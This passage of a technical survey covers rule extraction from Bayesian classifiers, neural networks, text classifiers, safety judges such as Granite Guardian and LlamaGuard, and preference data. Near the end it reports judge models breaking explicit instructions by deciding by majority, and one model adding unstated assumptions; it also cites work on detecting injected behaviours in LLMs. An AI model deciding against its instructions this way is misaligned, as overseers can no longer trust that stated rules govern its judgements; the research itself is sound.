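| Mushrooms | 22 | about 10¹⁴ | 43,638 |

A diagram with about 60,000 points took less than five seconds. But diagram size still grows exponentially with the number of features. For classifiers with random probabilities, going from 20 to 30 features increased the average size from about 1,500 points to 50,000. Chan and Darwiche considered up to 50 features practical. Shih and colleagues later proved that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, like exact inference in general networks.

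Naive Bayes is also the simplest case. Shih and colleagues extended compilation to networks shaped like trees, with a weaker limit on size, proportional to 2^(3n/4). *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) presents the newest method, which handles more general networks and any number of classes, and is much faster than its predecessor. It fixes the features a few at a time and uses the unobserved variables that connect them to the other features to check whether those others can still change the result. If a rival class is at least as probable as the class of interest in every state of those variables, the remaining features cannot reverse that, so the program skips them. The method assumes that the target has no parents and that the features have no children. The question about rain in the sprinkler network breaks both assumptions,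 but it is small enough to solve by hand.

A compiled classifier lets an auditor check all inputs instead of a sample. For the congressional votes, Shih and colleagues found that the classifier labels 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records "Republican". If the diagrams of two classifiers use the same feature order, a program can quickly check whether the classifiers ever give different answers. It can also check whether a favourable feature ever makes the decision less favourable. In the admissions example, passing the exam never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

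Exact rules can still be long. For the congressional votes, Shih and colleagues found 506 abductive explanations, each containing 9 to 13 of the 16 votes.

### What compilation discards

The diagram keeps the decisions but not the probabilities behind them. In the admissions example, it treats two admitted applicants alike even if their probabilities are 0.56 and 0.997. If the university raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the first applicant would no longer get in. The university would need a new diagram to reflect this, but it could still use the probabilities from the existing network.

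It is also impossible to reconstruct the network from its decisions. Chan and Darwiche describe a classifier that combines three pregnancy tests and answers "yes" if the probability of pregnancy is at least 0.9. The probability before any test is 0.87, but any value from 0.684 to just under 0.970 would produce the same answers for all eight combinations of results. Cutting the urine test's rate of missed pregnancies from 27% to 10% and its rate of false alarms from 10.7% to 5% would not change any answer either. The diagram would be identical, although a patient's probability of pregnancy could be quite different.

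Missing inputs are another problem. Suppose an applicant has work experience, poor grades and no earlier application, but the exam result is unknown. The network gives a probability of 0.33, so its output is "reject". The diagram stops at test 4, because this applicant would get in with a pass but not without one. Sometimes the missing value doesn't matter, since anyone with work experience and good grades gets in whatever the exam result. In general, though, the diagram needs complete inputs to produce an output.

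The diagram also covers only one target, admission. By the same count used for the sprinkler network, the five variables of the admissions network allow 5 × 81 = 405 questions. The diagram was built for the 16 in which admission is the target and all four features are known. A question such as how likely an admitted applicant is to have passed the exam still requires the network.

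## Extracting rules from neural networks

Compilation gives a Bayesian network classifier an exact set of rules, and researchers have tried to extract such rules from neural networks since 1988. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 81 methods for feedforward networks, 78 of them global. The task is in one respect easier than for Bayesian networks, because a neural network classifier has a fixed target and fixed inputs, and the rules only have to predict that target from those inputs.

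Extracted rules are normally executable because they are meant to classify as the network does. Their antecedents test the network's inputs, and their consequents are its classes. Many methods return either a decision tree or rules for one class with a default for everything else, so every input gets exactly one class.

### Weights or answers

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed the standard taxonomy of these methods in 1995. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues summarise it, the taxonomy compares the form of the rules, their quality, the computing cost, whether the method needs a special kind of network or training, and how much of the network's interior it uses. Later surveys mainly sort methods by their use of the interior:

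- Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then join them into rules that lead from inputs to outputs.
- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its answers.
- Eclectic methods use some information from inside the network but relate its inputs directly to its outputs.

Pedagogical methods work on any classifier that one can query. Decompositional and eclectic methods need access to the network's internals, and some, such as NeuroRule, also simplify the network to make extraction easier.

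### From one unit to an m-of-n condition

A decompositional method can start with a single unit. Take one with three yes-or-no inputs: over 60, smoker and high blood pressure. Each has a weight of 1, and the unit becomes active if the total exceeds 1.5. One true input isn't enough, but any two are, so three rules describe the unit:

- IF over 60 AND smoker THEN active
- IF over 60 AND high blood pressure THEN active
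- IF smoker AND high blood pressure THEN active

Because the weights are equal, only the number of true inputs matters. A single m-of-n condition can therefore replace all three rules:

IF at least 2 of {over 60, smoker, high blood pressure} THEN active

A 5-of-10 condition replaces 252 AND rules, and a 10-of-20 condition replaces 184,756. A program that looks for the AND rules by trying every subset of n inputs also has to check up to 2ⁿ subsets. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik therefore search directly for m-of-n conditions.

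Training rarely produces equal weights, so their method has to make them equal first. Their example is a unit with seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. A, C and F have weights close to 6, and the other inputs have weights close to 1. The method has six steps:

1. Group inputs with similar weights.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight, here 6.1 for A, C and F and 1.1 for the rest.
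3. Drop any group that never decides whether the unit is active. One large weight plus all four small ones comes to 10.5, which is too low, while two large weights alone come to 12.2. The small weights therefore never matter.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write the unit as a rule: IF 6.1 × (number of A, C and F that are true) > 10.9 THEN active.
6. Simplify the rule if possible: IF at least 2 of {A, C, F} THEN active.

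The third step is usually less clear-cut than this. The program then drops a group if every training example it classified correctly with the group is still classified correctly without it, but this doesn't guarantee the same for new inputs.

The method assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, and that units keep their meanings during training. Towell and Shavlik could assume this because they built their networks from experts' rules, so most units stood for a named concept from the start. They acknowledge that networks with random starting weights violate the assumptions.

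One of their tests was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The experts' original rules were right for only 50% of the examples. Towell and Shavlik turned these rules into a network with about 3,000 connections, trained it, and extracted new rules that were about as accurate as the network on unseen DNA. Many of the new rules accept a partial match with a short sequence where the experts had required an exact match. However, Towell and Shavlik call the list "somewhat murky". Four of the eight rules for the two parts of a promoter are weighted sums that the last step could not simplify.

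In earlier tests, the extracted rules were more accurate than the networks. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes some of what a network has learned from chance patterns in the training data, which would mean that the rules did not reproduce the networks exactly.

### Joining rules across layers

Rules for single units are only useful to most readers once they connect the inputs to the output. The staircase lamp network shows how to join them. Its output depends on two middle units, and this rule describes the dependence:

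IF h₁ > 0.5 AND h₂ ≤ 0.5 THEN on

The first condition holds if switch a or switch b is up. The second holds if a or b is down. Substituting these alternatives into the rule gives four combinations. Two are impossible because they require the same switch to be both up and down. The other two, a up with b down and b up with a down, are the rules that describe the lamp.

In *DeepRED*, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen automate rule extraction for networks with several hidden layers. DeepRED first learns a decision tree that predicts the class from the values in the last hidden layer. For each condition in that tree, such as h₁ > 0.5, it learns another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds. It continues down to the inputs, then substitutes the rules layer by layer and deletes impossible rules and redundant conditions. Zilke and colleagues class Towell and Shavlik's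 method as eclectic, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues class it as decompositional.

The substitution becomes difficult in deep networks because the number of rules can grow very quickly with each layer. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each can be met in four ways, each requiring two conditions in the layer below. Substitution then gives 4³ = 64 rules with six conditions each. If each of those conditions can also be met in four ways, each of the 64 rules becomes 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, for a total of 262,144. Deleting impossible and redundant parts along the way helps, but often not enough.

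Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five networks with two to five hidden layers, the widest of which had 40 units. They limited each run to about 10 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours. Of 141 runs, 65 failed, 54 of them for lack of memory. For a network that read handwritten digits from 784 pixels, only 4 of 21 runs succeeded, all of them after the program had removed less important pixels.

DeepRED did best on an extended version of the lamp problem, with eight switches instead of two and a lamp that lights when an odd number of them are up. Zilke and colleagues built the network for this problem by hand. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on all the others. An ordinary decision tree learned from the network's outputs for the same inputs never did better than guessing on the rest. The network's internal structure therefore contained information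 that was missing from a sample of its outputs. But even perfect rules for this problem are long, with 128 rules of eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. DeepRED's advantage also depends on the problem. On one of two other artificial datasets, which a decision tree can represent easily, the tree learned from outputs gave better rules than DeepRED.

### Keeping the hidden units in the rules

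According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, ECLAIRE, a decompositional method from 2021, was a response to the exponential running time of DeepRED and a related method, REM-D. Another remedy, used in *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026), is to skip the substitution. Like DeepRED, Trieu and Son's program learns rules for each layer, but it keeps the conditions on hidden units as intermediate conclusions. It writes the rules in answer set programming, a logic language, so standard software can work out their conclusions.

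Their example is a network for the original two-switch problem, with two hidden layers. If A is a unit in the first hidden layer and B a unit in the second, the extracted program amounts to six rules:

- IF both inputs are 0 THEN A is low
- IF both inputs are 1 THEN A is high
- IF A is low THEN B is low
- IF A is high THEN B is low
- IF B is low THEN the answer is 0
- IF B is not low THEN the answer is 1

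"Low" and "high" stand for numerical thresholds, such as A ≤ 0.22. If rules for both classes apply in a larger program, it outputs the class with more matching rules and uses confidence to break ties.

The program's size grows only in proportion to the network's. But a reader now has to follow conclusions about unnamed hidden units, and Trieu and Son concede that a large program may be hard to inspect.

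They tested the method on two synthetic datasets of cases with ten random numbers between 0 and 1. In the first, the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units classified 96.3% of cases correctly, and the extracted rules classified 94.0% correctly. In the second, the class also depends on the third number, and accuracy fell from 91.9% for the network to 83.4% for the rules. For one network design, ECLAIRE's rules were 99.5% accurate on one part of the first dataset but only about 65% accurate on another, while the accuracy of xDNN(ASP)'s rules varied less.

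These tests provide little evidence about deep networks or real data. They also don't measure fidelity, because Trieu and Son only compare the accuracy of the rules with that of the network. With accuracies of 96.3% and 94.0%, the rules and the network could agree on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of cases.

### Exact rules for small networks

DeepRED and xDNN(ASP) learn their rules from training cases, so the rules may differ from the network on other inputs. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) instead calculates rules from the weights. It relies on units that replace negative numbers with zero, so each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum.

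Their example is a network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not by colour and size. Each of its two hidden units adds a number for the colour to a number for the size, subtracts 5, and replaces a negative result with zero:

| Unit | Red | Yellow | Small | Medium | Big |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| n₂ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The answer is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is above zero. For a yellow tomato, n₁ is zero whatever the size, because even 1 + 2 − 5 is negative. So is n₂, because 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The score is then −1, and colour alone settles the answer. For a red tomato, both units are 0 if it is small and 1 if it is medium or big, which gives scores of −1 and 1. The complete rule set is:

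- IF red AND medium THEN ripe
- IF red AND big THEN ripe
- otherwise not ripe

In a larger network, the program passes these regions and their formulas from layer to layer, splitting a region wherever the next unit changes behaviour. The final rules give the network's answer for every input.

The guarantee holds only if every input comes from a fixed list of categories, so the user has to sort numbers such as age into ranges before training. The network must also choose between two classes, and its hidden units must replace negative numbers with zero, as in the example, or follow some other function made of straight pieces. NN2Rules can only approximate the smooth, S-shaped functions of older networks, by treating those units as on or off.

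Lal and Mithal tested networks with just nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next:

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

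A list of 12,802 rules is too long for anyone to read. It is this long partly because of a shortcut that makes the program faster. The program considers features in a fixed order, and a rule may mention a feature only if it also mentions all the earlier ones. If colour came before size, "IF small THEN not ripe" would have to appear twice, once for red and once for yellow.

The short list keeps only rules that at least one training case satisfies. Lal and Mithal conclude from its high fidelity that shortening the list is safe, but their results give a reason for caution. When the network was wrong about a test case, the short list gave the same answer only 53% of the time for nursery admissions and 54% for cars. These percentages are rough because the networks made few mistakes on the two datasets, but someone looking for a network's errors may need the rules that no training case satisfies.

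### TREPAN: learning a tree from queries

A pedagogical method does not need to look at a network's weights, so it works the same way for any number of layers. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik describe the classic example, TREPAN, which uses the network as an oracle that can classify any input. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree grows. With 300 patients, an average of only 19 remain on each branch after four yes-or-no tests. TREPAN can generate more patients and use the network to classify them.

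It builds the tree as follows:

1. Replace the true class of every training case with the network's answer, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf where a new test could most increase fidelity.
3. Draw random inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to that leaf, and ask the network to classify them. Continue until there are at least 1,000 cases, including training cases.
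4. Find the single test that best separates the network's classes, then try to extend it to an m-of-n condition.
5. Split the leaf with this test. For each new leaf, ask the network about more inputs, and close the leaf if at least 95% of its cases almost certainly belong to one class.
6. Return to step 2 until no open leaves remain or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

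To choose a leaf in the second step, TREPAN calculates

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity covers only those inputs. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, where fidelity is 0.95, and 10% reach another, where it is 0.6. Their values are 0.02 and 0.04, so TREPAN splits the smaller leaf first. This best-first order puts a limited number of tests where they correct the most disagreements.

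TREPAN also searches for an m-of-n condition in small steps. Each step adds a test and either keeps m the same or raises it by one, as long as this separates the classes better. For example, TREPAN can move from "smoker" to "at least 1 of {smoker, over 60}" or to "at least 2 of {smoker, over 60}".

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with two kinds of tree learned directly from the data. C4.5 uses ordinary tests, and ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n conditions. These are their results from 1995 on cases outside the training data:

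| Domain | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

In every domain, TREPAN's small tree was less accurate than the network but more accurate than both trees learned from the data alone, although its advantage over them on promoters was not statistically significant. Learning from the network helped, probably because the network could label as many extra cases as TREPAN needed.

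For promoters, the tree was a decent classifier, but its fidelity to the network was lower than its accuracy. The tree and the network predicted different classes in 14.3% of cases. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of them was right each time, and the three-point gap between their accuracies implies that the tree was right in about four out of ten of these cases.

The networks were small, with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units, and the inputs were tables or DNA sequences with 13 to 64 features. The method doesn't require a small network, but a tree with 15 tests can't match every function a larger network might compute.

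TREPAN's queries can be unrealistic because it draws each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, ignoring the other features except where the tests on the path require otherwise. Suppose 40% of the people in a census are husbands and a third are women. About 13% of the queries would then describe female husbands, who are almost absent from the real records. The network still has to classify them, but its training gives us no reason to expect sensible answers. TREPAN may then use some of its few tests to separate cases that almost never occur. Fidelity on real test cases, as in the table, shows whether the final tree is still good, but not how much better it might have been with realistic queries.

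### Recent rules for clinical tables

Rule extraction is no longer the main focus of research on symbolic explanation. Stan and colleagues counted 79 studies of extraction among 273 published from 2017 to mid-2025. They found that growth in research on extraction had levelled off, while systems that combine networks with symbolic reasoning from the start had become more common.

Pedagogical extraction is still used for tabular data. For example, in *From MLPs to Logic* (July 2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie applied it to two medical datasets. They fitted a decision tree to a network's outputs, turned its paths into rules, and removed rules that contributed little to the predictions. For breast cancer, this cut 14 rules to 4, with 92% accuracy compared with the network's 94%. For diabetes, it cut 31 rules to 8, with 73% accuracy compared with the network's 77%.

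These lists are short, but it is unclear how well they describe the networks. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but don't report a value for it. The accuracies are consistent with any fidelity from 86% to 98% for breast cancer and from 50% to 96% for diabetes. In some tests, they also removed rules because accuracy rose without them, but some of those rules may have correctly copied the network's mistakes.

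### Language models that classify text

Text is harder to describe with rules because a test such as "contains the word *bad*" misses most of what a language model responds to. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) extracted rules from language models fine-tuned for one classification task, such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. The models had between 0.8 billion and about 4 billion parameters, far more than the networks in the earlier experiments but far fewer than the largest language models.

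J-Miner translates the model's internal state at each point in the text into a list of related vocabulary words. Each variable stands for a word, such as "amazing", and is true if that word appears on any of these lists. J-Miner picks the variables that best separate the model's answers and fits a rule to them. The rule is either a logical formula with at most five conditions or a weighted sum with a threshold.

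On six tasks with two classes, weighted sums of 16 variables matched the 0.8-billion-parameter models on an average of 88.8% of unseen texts, ranging from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. A single variable matched them on 76.7%. Similar rules about the words in the text averaged only about 72%.

The names of the variables can mislead readers. For the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" is true because of the word "soooo". On average, fewer than one in ten of a variable's activations occurred in a text that contained the word it is named after. A rule that mentions "amazing" therefore describes the model's internal state rather than the text.

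This also means that the rules can't be executed on their own, because checking their conditions requires the model. Gao and colleagues solve this by training a much smaller network, with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text. Replacing the original model with this network raised fidelity to 91.1%, and to 93.3% when the network was also trained on the original model's final answers.

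The rise is suspicious, because the reader was often wrong about the variables. It got all 16 right for fewer than one text in five, and got about four wrong on average. Gao and colleagues found that most of the resulting changes in the score moved it towards the model's answer. The reader had partly learned to predict that answer and set the variables to match. A network of the same size that predicted the answer without any rules achieved 92.8%. The combined system copies the classifier well, but its higher fidelity isn't evidence that the rules capture the model's reasons. The reader is also a neural network, so part of what the rules were meant to explain is still opaque.

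Gao and colleagues mention two related methods. NeuroLogic (2025) writes rules about individual units and connects them to keywords. MechaRule (2026) searches for small groups of units whose removal disrupts the behaviour a rule describes.

### Rules for attention features

A language model that writes text has no short list of classes to put after THEN. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) instead gives rules for small parts of one such model, GPT-2 small from 2019. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In its attention layers, several components called heads work in parallel, each bringing information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For each head, Friedman and colleagues trained a small auxiliary network to split the head's output into features, patterns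 that are active in some texts and absent from others.

People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Friedman and colleagues used the head's weights to calculate how much attention the current word pays to an earlier one, and whether the earlier one strengthens or weakens the feature. They found three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one word follows another at any distance. For instance, one feature responds to "If" followed later by "then".
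- An absence rule suppresses a feature. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address, but "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and weakens the response.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to respond more strongly when "games" appears several times.

Absence rules are easy to miss when reading examples, because the texts that activate a feature do not show what would have suppressed it. To check such rules in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues added the distracting word to the start of texts that activated the feature. The feature's response weakened as they added more copies.

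They then used skip-gram rules to predict whether a feature would be active at a given point in a text. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but the rules were less accurate in later layers.

The test was easier than applying the rules to ordinary text because, for each feature, it compared the 100 strongest responses with 100 cases of no response and left out the weak responses in between. Using equal numbers of active and inactive cases also makes the rules look more accurate. If a rule catches every active case but gives false alarms for 5% of the inactive ones, 95% of its positive predictions would be right in a balanced test, but only 17% would be right in normal text where the feature is active at 1% of positions.

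Even perfect rules of this kind would predict only whether a feature is active, not which word the model outputs next. They don't cover the feed-forward layers that process the results of attention, or how features from one layer combine in the next. A condition in the first layer, such as "If", refers to a word that anyone can look for, but conditions in later layers refer to other features, so a reader needs more rules to know when they hold.

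## Plain-language rules applied by a language model

A program can check whether a patient is over 60 or whether a text contains the word "bad", but it has no formal test for a rule such as "harmful if it asks how to make a weapon, even in a fictional setting". No list of words defines a request for weapon instructions or a fictional setting. On its own, the rule is a textual summary, but a language model can read it alongside any new text and answer "harmful" or "harmless". Whether that makes the rule executable depends on how much of the answer comes from the rule and how much from the language model.

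### From single verdicts to BECAUSE-DESPITE rules

GloVE, which joins local rules through a graph, produces rules of this kind to describe a judge, a language model that grades or classifies text. Jasmina Gajcin and colleagues at IBM Research applied it to Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two models that flag harmful content, in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*.

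A companion method, CLoVE, first explains single verdicts. One judge wrongly flagged the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE explains this in four steps:

1. A separate language model gives reasons for each possible verdict and condenses them into short concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each verdict. Here they are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
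3. A language model checks whether these words support each concept, and CLoVE drops the concepts they don't support.
4. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry.

Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies the concepts are enough to change the judge's verdict, but none of these steps tests that. LIME changes only words, and no step removes a concept and reruns the judge. The concepts are therefore another model's interpretation of the words that influenced the judge.

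GloVE then combines many local explanations into a graph, with a node for each concept and an arrow from every BECAUSE concept to every DESPITE concept in the same explanation. In each round, it picks a group of similar concepts that support the same verdict, and a language model suggests labels for the group. For example, "asks how to build a bomb" and "asks how to make a gun" might get the label "weapon-making request". A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each label follows from each concept. GloVE picks the label that follows from the most concepts, merges those concepts, and keeps their arrows. After the last round, each remaining concept becomes the IF part of a rule, and the concepts its arrows point to become the DESPITE part.

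Gajcin and colleagues call the result "provably faithful", but their proofs concern only the merging, not how often the rules match the judge. One proof shows that the graph keeps its structure. The other gives a lower limit on the probability of a merged concept, and the limit shrinks with each round. If FactReasoner's threshold were 0.9, five rounds would multiply the limit by 0.59.

### Applying the rules to a new text

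Under GloVE's procedure, a rule with a DESPITE part applies only to a text that contains the IF concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts, which isn't what "despite" means in English. Most people would assume that the rule IF weapon-making request DESPITE video game context THEN harmful also covers a weapon-making request with no mention of a game. It doesn't, so another rule has to cover that more dangerous request.

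Conflicts are also likely. If the judge flags one question about weapons in a game but allows another, GloVE can produce both of these rules:

- IF weapon-making request DESPITE video game context THEN harmful
- IF video game context DESPITE weapon-making request THEN harmless

Every text that satisfies one of the two rules also satisfies the other. The procedure for extracting rules sets neither a priority between them nor a default for texts that match no rule. The experiments must have used some method for handling these cases, and anyone who wants to apply the rules needs to know what it was.

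### Fidelity on seven datasets

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that, according to *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025), combines local explanations into a small logic program resembling a decision tree. GELPE's conditions are about individual words, so checking them doesn't require a language model. These are the shares of texts on which each method's rules matched the judge:

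| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

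GloVE was far better for Granite Guardian, with an average of 0.85 against 0.52. For LlamaGuard, GELPE was slightly ahead, with 0.80 against 0.78.

GloVE's highest fidelity scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so a rule that labels every request harmful would match any judge that flags them all. On BeaverTails, OpenAIMod, SafeRLHF and XSTest, GloVE's fidelity ranged from 0.57 to 0.84.

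GELPE's lead on OpenAIMod is also less impressive than it looks, because its F1 score was only 0.28, against 0.67 for GloVE. F1 is low when rules miss many cases of a class or wrongly assign many texts to it, so GELPE's rules probably matched LlamaGuard mostly on harmless texts. But some of the F1 scores can't be right. On SimpleSafetyTests with Granite Guardian, GloVE has an F1 of 0.99 and a fidelity of 0.95, which means its rules disagree with the judge on 5% of texts. With that much disagreement, F1 can't be above about 0.98.

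Small differences mean little, because a second experiment, which tested GloVE with and without FactReasoner, gave different figures for the full method, such as 0.74 instead of 0.83 on OpenAIMod with Granite Guardian. The results of this experiment also depended heavily on the labels. Without FactReasoner, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 0.99 to 0 on SimpleSafetyTests but rose from 0.93 to 1 on HarmBench.

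Gajcin and colleagues also pasted unrelated content around 100 OpenAIMod texts. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. This is a defect in an explanation, because the rules stopped describing Granite Guardian's judgments where it started to fail, but Gajcin and colleagues present it as robustness. If the rules and Granite Guardian were about equally accurate before the change, as they were on the full dataset, they agreed on at most about 70% of the altered texts.

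### Written principles from people's choices

Inverse Constitutional AI also produces plain-language rules for a language model to apply, but they describe a set of choices. Developers often train language models on pairs of responses in which a person or an AI has marked the better one. In constitutional AI, a model makes such choices by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process and derived the principles from the choices. They look for the constitution c that maximises

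agreement(original choices, choices of model M when it reads c)

where c has at most n principles. The reader, M, is therefore part of the definition. The search has five steps:

1. A language model sees each pair and the choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
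4. A language model applies each principle to each pair and votes for one response or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top n.

A principle that is right for 40 pairs and wrong for 25 ranks above one that is right for 12 and wrong for none.

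Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can fit the choices even if nobody used it to make them, and that very different constitutions can fit equally well. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models produced constitutions for the same dataset, and each reconstructed about 66% of unseen choices. One constitution favoured responses that express understanding of the user's concern, while the other favoured responses that invite further elaboration or give advice on managing cash flow.

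### Is such a text an executable rule set?

The argument that it is has four premises:

1. An executable rule set needs only a procedure that works for every input without the original model.
2. A language model can decide whether a plain-language condition holds for any text.
3. Instructions can specify what it should answer when rules conflict or none applies.
4. The language model that reads the rules can be a different one from the model they describe.

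If all four are true, the rules and their reader together are executable, but it doesn't follow that the text is executable on its own. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) express this point by writing the output for a response x to a prompt p as J(p, x; r), where J is the language model and r the rules. They treat one model with two sets of rules as two different evaluators. By the same reasoning, one set of rules with two models is also two evaluators.

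Even a rule such as "age > 60" needs something to apply it to a patient, but every working computer gets the same result, so an explanation can leave the computer out. Readers may disagree, however, about whether a novelist's question about explosives has a "fictional setting". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even a clear definition of harmful content leaves many borderline cases, and that a model has to choose one interpretation of an ambiguous rule to apply it.

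The second premise is about what a language model can do, but the model reading the rules may instead ignore them and judge the text by its own idea of harm. GloVE limits this by having the model check whether separate concepts are present instead of giving a verdict. This works less well for a concept such as "genuine inquiry", which already contains much of the verdict. In the extreme case, merging could produce the rule "IF harmful request THEN harmful". Its fidelity would only measure how often two language models agree about harm, and a person reading the rule would learn nothing about the judge.

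A language model also may not follow instructions for handling conflicts between rules. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six language models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The models were to pick a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to answer that the rules don't decide. All six handled every clear case correctly, but on the 1,345 conflicts they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, 577 of these picks stayed with the same response. All 577 went to the response that was better on more criteria, although the instructions explicitly banned deciding by majority.

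Three models that reasoned before answering broke the instructions only twice in 9,720 judgements. But better reasoning can't determine which rule takes priority when the rules don't specify it. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the actual responses and no instructions for handling conflicts. In 29.8% of 400 presentations, it picked a winner without stating the assumption it had added.

Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles is "not yet an executable decision rule" because it doesn't include a method for combining them. They compared two ways of using the same 30 principles. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, a language model applied each principle separately and a program counted the votes. The two methods chose the same response in only 73% of cases. The vote count is a complete procedure for combining the principles, although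 a reader must still apply each one.

Clifford and colleagues then filtered out weak principles and rewrote others using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%. The vote count's accuracy in reconstructing the original choices rose from 60.7% to 64.6%. A model that read the whole list was only slightly more accurate, at 65.5%, because the clearer principles left it less to add.

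### Taking the rules away or changing them

The simplest way to find out what the rules contribute is to have the same language model judge without them. Findeis and colleagues did this for several datasets. In the flipped version of AlpacaEval, they reversed every choice, so the response people had rejected counted as the better one. PRISM records the preferences of people from many countries, and groups A and B consist of people born in different regions.

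| Choices to reconstruct | Reader | No rules | Rules from these choices | Other group's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | – |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% | – |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% | – |
| PRISM, group A | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| PRISM, group B | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 61.5% | 37.9% |

On the original AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 68.5% of the time when given the principles, but it did better without them. It already shared most of the annotators' preferences. The PRISM results are stronger evidence for the principles because each group's principles raised agreement with its own choices and lowered agreement with the other group's. However, Findeis and colleagues derived and tested these principles on the same choices, so some of the gain may come from overfitting.

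The flipped choices seem to show that GPT-4o followed principles it would normally reject, but the principles may have worked partly as a signal to reverse its usual choices. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such principles may make a model adopt an "opposite persona", which reverses its usual preferences even for pairs that the principles don't cover. Reversing GPT-4o's own choices matched 72.3% of the flipped data, more than the constitution did.

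GloVE has been compared with GELPE and with a version of itself that lacks FactReasoner, but neither published comparison shows how well its reader would match the judge without rules. If the reader matched Granite Guardian on 80% of OpenAIMod texts without rules, a fidelity of 0.83 would be weak evidence in the rules' favor.

A stricter test would keep GloVE's concepts but assign "harmful" and "harmless" to them at random. The prompt would have the same length and vocabulary, but fidelity should fall sharply if the reader uses the rules. In a related test, Findeis and colleagues replaced the principles selected for the flipped AlpacaEval choices with random candidates, and agreement fell from 66.4% to 40.8%.

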